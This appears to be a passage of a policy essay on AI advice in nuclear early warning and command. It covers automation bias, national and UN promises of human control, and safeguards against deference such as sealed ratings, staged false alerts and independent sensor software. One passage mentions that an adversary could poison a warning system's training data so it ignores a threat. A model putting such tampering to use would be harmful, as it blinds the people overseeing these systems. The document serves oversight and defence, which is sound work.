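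| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes, about equally for algorithm and expert |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The second experiment supports the idea that people welcome advice that confirms a prejudice, but it also suggests that they welcome it just as much from a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this was because the civil servants took part soon after a national scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefits fraud, partly because it used a discriminatory algorithm. They may be right, but there was no earlier sample of civil servants to compare. Officials may instead be more careful than other people, or they may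 have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

Amoroso and colleagues cite these experiments for the possibility that users accept recommendations only when they confirm existing intuitions or stereotypes. The results support a weaker claim, because the effect was a matter of degree and was absent among the professionals. They also concern stereotypes about ethnic groups, whereas a leader's beliefs about an adversary may rest on years of briefings. A leader looking for a pretext also chooses which advice to ask for. An experiment that gives everyone the same advice can't detect that, and designing one that could would be difficult.

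### When approval creates a real duty to check

Defenders of human approval can accept much of this and still want the officer to sign the assessment, because software cannot be held accountable. An officer who signs knows she may have to defend her judgment, so she has a reason to check the assessment. Investigators can also see from her signature whom to question, and everyone on the call knows who has the power to refuse.

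Some evidence suggests that accountability improves checking. Jovchevski and colleagues report a study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues in which people who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer commission and omission errors with an automated aid than people who had to answer for a narrower part of the task or for nothing. An officer who will have to explain how fast she reported may therefore get none of the benefit. Responsibility in general is not enough either. Few professionals have a clearer legal duty than pilots, but in an early simulator study, 75 percent of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist wrongly told them to, compared with 25 percent of those using a traditional checklist.

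Jovchevski and colleagues offer a way to tell when the officer really has this duty. They distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, she negligently fails to look at evidence within her reach that contradicts the alert. In the strong kind, which they call deference, she looks at the evidence but follows the alert because she trusts the software more. Both kinds require evidence that someone with her training could recognise as contradicting the alert with reasonable time and effort. If her display fuses the satellite and radar data into one score, or she has no time to look at anything else, she has no such evidence and her error is not automation bias. If Lavender's reviewers really had too little time, Jovchevski and colleagues would attribute errors like those reported to wrongful use of the system.

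An officer has a duty to check a machine's advice only if she can check it. If she can't but must sign anyway, she is in the position Elish describes, and her signature misleads the commander as well as harming her.

Jovchevski and colleagues also say that when she can check the alert, she must be able to justify her report with reasons specific to this case, such as a radar that shows nothing or an exercise the adversary announced last month. They argue that the software usually being right is not a good enough reason when lives are at stake, because the human is there to treat the alert as something that could be wrong. They suggest that an error made through deference is morally worse than the same error made by a machine to which people had openly given the decision.

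A good record is evidence, and Jovchevski and colleagues accept that following a machine can be rational, especially when it far outperforms people on a task they can't verify. Missile warning may become such a task. But the commander can find out the software's record without her. He needs her for what she knows about this particular track, so an endorsement based only on the record gives him nothing new and should not raise his estimate. This is a stronger argument for their rule in a warning centre than the moral one, because it holds even if deferring to the software is the most accurate policy.

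Experts who have already reached their own view sometimes show the strong kind of deference. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned their own estimate for the AI's in 67 of 560 cases, which made the answer worse in 38 and better in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. A record of only the final answers would not show which ones had changed, so the defenders' second advantage, the record, depends on what the centre writes down and when.

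The power to refuse can also be weaker than it looks. Jovchevski and colleagues describe organisations that require a lengthy justification from people who depart from the software's recommendation but none from those who follow it. Their medical example is NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse. Doctors who prescribe against its recommendations may be flagged as overprescribers. If a warning centre worked like this, an officer would still have the formal right to reject an alert, but a commander could infer little from her accepting one.

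## Rules and safeguards for independent human judgment

A commander can learn something from an officer's approval only if the officer could have checked and rejected the machine's advice. That depends on choices officials make long before an alarm, such as what the officer's screen shows, how much time she gets and what she has to write down. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep nuclear weapons, or the decision to use them, under human control. Most of these promises would still hold if software wrote everything the decision-maker read.

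### What the official promises cover

One of the earliest promises about human control of nuclear weapons also has the widest reach. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Warning officers' ratings and intelligence summaries inform that decision, so the wording covers advice, which most other promises do not clearly do. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, quotes many of these other promises.

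| Commitment | Key words | Does it cover advice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France, UK and US, July 2022 | "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
| US and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No, only the decision |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No, only the steps after the decision |
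| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" of NC3 systems | Partly: warning systems, but not intelligence work outside NC3 |
| US report to the treaty's members, May 2026 | a human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |
| Russian report to the treaty's members, 2026 | human judgment has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
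| India, October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | No, only the decision |

The United States spent a couple of years trying to get China to match its wording. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under President Biden, said in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, that the 2024 statement was much simpler and less expansive. He would not call it an agreement and said only that the same sentence appeared in two accounts of one meeting.

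The American statute is narrower still. It provides, among other things, that AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out the President's decision. That principle protects the steps after he decides, so a system in which software wrote his whole briefing could comply with it.

The US report of May 2026 went back to the word "informing", and the Arms Control Association reads it as reaffirming the earlier policy, but the wording differs slightly. The 2022 policy required a human for "all actions critical to" informing the President, while the new text requires a human in the loop for informing him. An agency could meet the new wording with one person at the end of an automated chain. The drafters may only have meant to shorten the phrase.

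Even the widest wording doesn't specify what the human has to do. An officer who only repeats an AI's score has still taken part in informing the President. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states had yet to specify which "informing" actions must be done by humans. The history of the American text suggests its drafters were not thinking mainly about advice. Chris McGuire, another former official, told ChinaTalk that he proposed a line on AI and nuclear decisions in 2021, that Pentagon staff found the idea weird, and that it got into the policy almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". He reads it as a rule about who orders a launch, and he wants AI throughout the rest of the system.

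The same 2022 paper includes a less well-known promise that may matter more for independent judgment. The three states said they would continue to set up procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. They did not say whether the eight minutes in Blair's schedule are sufficient.

### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) comes closest to describing the problem of advice. Its preamble warns of misleading outputs and "induced distortions in decision-making environments". It mentions automation bias only as a problem in training data and algorithm design, not in the people who read the results. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies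 that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Because the demand applies to command systems, it covers a fused score in a warning centre but not a language model's summary in an intelligence office.

Mexico proposed the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to a United Nations press release, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel). China, Pakistan and India abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

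Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the reasons that states gave:

- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the issue before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves.
- France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar, although it abstained.
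- Pakistan said that the text ignored risks outside nuclear command systems, and that it overlooked differences in how nuclear states run these systems and what they disclose.

*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American complaint about "centralized control over a critical technology". That complaint concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general.

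Three of the states that voted no had written the promise that covers advice, so their vote is poor evidence that they oppose human control and better evidence that they want to keep the option of using AI in warning and assessment.

The resolution is not binding, and the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) considers it limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. But it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October an Indian member of parliament told the Assembly's disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls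 and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The principle he then stated covered only the decision to use the weapons.

Su and colleagues report that some non-nuclear states dislike promises of human control because their officials fear these could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. The United States therefore left the principle of human control out of a 2023 declaration on military AI for which it was seeking other states' support.

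### Protecting the officer's own judgment

Since no official text says how a person should keep her judgment independent, the practical proposals have to do so.

When a track appears, the display could show the officer the sensor readings but withhold the software's score until she has entered her own rating. This guards against anchoring, because she can't start from a number she hasn't seen. It also gives her commander better information. In the earlier invented example, an officer without software reported at least medium confidence for 50 percent of real missiles and 2 percent of harmless tracks, so such a report is 25 times as likely for a real missile. A software alert had raised the chance of an attack from 0.1 to 9 percent. If her own rating agrees with the alert, the chance rises to about 71 percent, and if she reports no threat, it falls to about 5 percent. The calculation assumes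 that a track that fools the software is no more likely than others to fool her, which is optimistic.

The evidence for having people record a judgment before they see AI advice is indirect. The aircraft game always took an answer before showing any advice, and the Australian study showed the labels from the start, but the tasks differed too much to show what effect the order had. The pathologists still sometimes dropped an estimate they had already recorded in favour of the AI's. Recording a judgment first therefore does not prevent deference, but it leaves a record that an investigator can find. It works less well if a filter has already determined which tracks the officer sees. It probably suits intelligence analysts best, since they may have days to write down whether an exercise looks like cover for an attack before they open the machine's estimate.

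**Training on staged failures.** Instructors could plant wrong alerts in exercises so that officers learn how the software fails and do not come to trust it too much over years without incident. The best evidence is the simulated North Korean crisis, in which one earlier failure almost removed the effect of wrong advice. A two-minute lesson on overconfidence also improved officials' judgments somewhat, though it did not cover machines. Neither study tested whether trained people still believe a correct warning, so exercises should mix correct alerts with wrong ones.

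The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It is a proposal without results, but such tests could measure how often officers pass on wrong alerts. To show with 95 percent confidence that they pass on fewer than about 2 percent, a centre would need roughly 150 staged wrong alerts without one failure. An officer tested once a month would need more than twelve years. Thirty officers could do it in five months, but the result would describe the group, not each officer.

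Staged alerts can be mistaken for real ones, as happened in November 1979, when a simulation got into the live computers and caused a false alarm. Engineers can run exercises on separate equipment, but then officers know the alert is an exercise.

A fused score hides disagreement between sensors, so a display could show the satellite and radar readings beside it. The display could also list the reports that a summary left out. The officers of 1979 and 1980 used this kind of access to raw indicators to catch their false alarms. The cadets who resisted wrong advice could also see the aircraft for themselves.

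Decision-makers need time to examine the evidence as well as access to it. Participants in the North Korean simulation could see every indicator but had only seconds for each, and nearly a third of those with the trusted AI still launched. Explanations written by the software do not replace that examination, since they did little to help the doctors in the clinical study described earlier.

Nobody can read forty thousand reports, but an analyst can read a random twenty of those the software left out. If one in ten of the omitted reports matters, she has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that does. If one in a hundred matters, the chance is only about 18 percent. Sampling can expose a filter that often leaves out important reports, but it will usually miss a single omission, such as the announcement of an exercise that would have explained the rest.

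### Protecting the people who hear from her

Labels on machine-made content could deal with the unlabelled use that worries Shanahan. The label would have to stay with the content, so that an assessment built on a model's summary was labelled too. Officers would also have to mention the label on the conference call, where they say little more than "medium confidence".

A label's wording probably matters a good deal. "Made with AI" identifies only the origin of the advice, and the experiments with Israeli personnel and with players of a cooperation game found opposite reactions to that information. Either reaction could be wrong, since origin is a poor guide to accuracy. A label such as "these three reports rest on one program's output" addresses double-counting directly, and there is better evidence for this approach. When Enke and Zimmermann told participants to watch for overlapping estimates,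 double-counting fell, though it did not disappear.

Labels would also lose their value if every document carried one. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission of interpreting large streams of data. If that is accurate, a yes-or-no label would soon appear on nearly everything the command reads.

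Dual phenomenology already requires two kinds of sensor. Machine learning could weaken this rule without anyone breaking it if the same program, or two programs trained on the same simulated attacks, interpreted both the infrared and the radar data. A safeguard would extend the rule to the software, requiring separate code, separate training data and preferably separate contractors for each sensor.

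Two systems are much more likely to be wrong together if even a small share of their errors has a common cause. In an invented example, each system wrongly reports an attack in 1 of every 100 odd events, such as an unusual rocket launch. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 event in 10,000. If a tenth of the first system's errors come from a fault that the second shares, both are wrong in about 11 events in 10,000.

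This proposal has the strongest historical support, because in 1979 and 1980 officers rejected the false attacks after checking sensors whose data had not passed through the faulty equipment. It also helps the whole chain, whereas a sealed rating helps mainly the officer who makes it. The drawback is delay, because in Blair's schedule the radars confirm the attack only after the commander has briefed the President, who therefore benefits only if he waits.

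### More time to decide

Nearly all the other safeguards depend on decision-makers having enough time. A state can give them more by deciding not to launch until enemy warheads have landed, or by taking weapons off alert. India has sponsored a UN resolution since 1998 that criticises hair-trigger alerts, and Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) urges nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation to reduce the risk from AI.

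Even a short delay would help a great deal with false alarms about missiles in flight. Officers cleared the November 1979 alarm within minutes, and Petrov knew his was false in less than half an hour. Extra time helps less against a false forecast in a crisis that builds over days, because there is no expected impact time after which the absence of warheads would prove the forecast wrong. It also does not necessarily correct people who have no new evidence, as Enke and Zimmermann found when higher payments made their participants work longer.

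Governments do not seem to be moving in this direction. Su and colleagues write that states appear to be holding more firmly to postures that allow launch on warning. One reason is that states fear their own weapons would not survive an attack, and AI adds to that fear. Chinese experts worry that better American reconnaissance could find mobile missile launchers, and a US weapons laboratory warned in a 2024 report that AI and new sensors threaten American missile submarines. A government that doubts its weapons would survive has a reason to launch early, so AI that helps find weapons may take away the time people need to check an AI warning of attack.

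Some states are too close to their adversaries for most of these safeguards to work. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody could seal a rating, phone a radar site and read the raw data in that time. Of these safeguards, only a decision made in advance to wait for the missile to land would work there.

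### Whether to admit AI advice at all

A rule stricter than formal isolation would keep machine learning out of warning and assessment altogether. In those areas, it would address anchoring, missing options, hidden shared sources and misplaced trust, since there would be no machine advice to pass on.

McGuire calls "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong". He says it distorts a 2021 recommendation from the US National Security Commission on AI, which concerned only the authority to use nuclear weapons. He expects AI to bring large benefits for early warning and detection. The Federation of American Scientists also supports using AI in NC3, with a common framework for assessing its risks, and thinks that faster processing of satellite and radar data could give leaders more time.

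The strict rule seems to have few named defenders, because most critics of nuclear AI focus on launch authority or careless adoption, but their arguments can be combined into a serious case for it. Mennesson and Harjani note that developers have little data for training such systems and few benchmarks for testing them, so good results in simulation may not carry over to real operations. They add that an adversary could poison the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat, and that nobody might notice until a crisis. Few people would be allowed to examine the secret system for this tampering. The safeguards described above have not been tested with real warning crews either, so a government that admits AI because of them is relying on something as unproven as the AI. In the North Korean simulation, participants without AI launched least.

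The better the software, the more a state loses by excluding it. In the earlier invented table, an officer with software and a separate view of the radar reported 5 percent of harmless tracks and 93 percent of real missiles, compared with 2 and 50 percent without software. If a centre saw 10,000 ambiguous harmless tracks for every real attack, going without software would mean 300 fewer false reports but would lower its chance of recognising the attack by 43 percentage points. A state whose forces can survive an attack might accept that, because it can retaliate later and false reports are dangerous. A state that expects to lose its forces would probably refuse. If the software also cut false reports, as the filter Northrop Grumman was developing is meant to, a state that excluded it would do worse on both measures. It would also lose time, and in Blair's account the President has only eight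 minutes.

Excluding AI from nuclear command also requires defining AI. Mennesson and Harjani count only systems trained on data, not those that follow programmed rules. Yet the Federation of American Scientists says that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, and Strategic Command calls the technology integral. A ban would therefore remove tools that staff rely on. It would also apply only within the nuclear command system, although the intelligence that shapes a leader's view of the adversary comes from outside it.

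The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, because neither wants software to decide and they disagree over particular uses. A workable rule would depend on whether the person receiving the output can check it in the time she has. It would allow a program that flags a faulty sensor, since she can look at the other sensors, and one that sorts reports for an analyst with a week to write. It would not allow a program that combines readings into a single score during a missile warning, unless the separate readings stay on the screen and somebody has time to read them. Under this rule, the same tool might be acceptable in Washington and unacceptable in Islamabad.

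Another compromise would let software block steps towards nuclear use but never start them. Arms Control Today proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to escalation. These would be software barriers, whereas the firebreak view relies on human judgment. The idea makes sense for a state that fears a false alarm more than a missed attack. It would do little about AI advice, though, because a barrier that blocks a machine's commands can't stop a President whom a machine has persuaded.

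### Promises that outsiders can't inspect

Any such rule is hard to verify in another country. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government can install software after they leave. To prove that machine learning does not process radar data before its officers see it, a government would have to show outsiders how its warning system works, and therefore how to deceive it. Vaddi calls the integration of AI into each country's military a well-kept secret, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no way to verify human control in other countries. Even an inspector watching an officer at work could not tell whether she was exercising independent judgment. Inspection has also become harder because the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in early 2026.

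Verification matters less for some of these measures than for others. Secretly dropping a limit on missiles gives a state an advantage over its rival, but secretly ending officers' training to catch false alarms gains it very little and puts it in danger, so most governments have reason to keep that safeguard even without outside checks. Verification matters more for excluding AI if leaders believe that AI speeds up warning, because each side would then suspect the other of cheating. Su and colleagues consider blanket prohibitions unlikely because states want any strategic advantage they can get. They suggest agreements about behaviour instead, modelled on the 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea. They also point to cooperation between nuclear states on the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, which shows that rivals can sometimes improve each other's safety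 without revealing everything.

Changes in nuclear posture are easier to see than changes in software. Bombers without weapons on board are visible to inspectors and sometimes to satellites, and warheads stored away from their missiles take time to reinstall. A government that wants credible evidence of another's caution might do better to ask for more decision time than for an AI ban. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that cooperative agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

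### When a safeguard becomes a formality

Any of these measures can remain in the rules after it has stopped working. An officer who has to enter a rating before she sees the score may type "no threat" each time to see the score sooner. If exercises follow a predictable schedule, crews will be sceptical only when they expect one. After a budget cut, the second system may start using the first one's software while the rules still describe two independent sources. The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar drift in the human role, from making the decision to watching the machine make it. A state could also meet the UN resolution's request for a published policy by publishing one sentence.

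Warning centres learn within about half an hour that a track was harmless, because nothing lands, so they can count how often officers caught the software's mistakes. If a program wrongly flags 25 of 500 harmless tracks, an officer who catches 70 percent of these errors will overrule it 17 or 18 times, and one who catches a tenth of them will overrule it two or three times. If there are no overrulings in an officer's log, her check has probably become a formality, however carefully she filled in the forms. Intelligence offices can't measure this as easily, since the truth about an adversary's intentions may take years to come out or never do so.

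Forms that require officers to give a reason only when they reject an alert push them towards accepting it. Requiring a reason for either decision would remove that push, but it would take time that a warning crew may not have. If supervisors judged individual officers by how often they overruled the system, some would start rejecting correct alerts to look independent.
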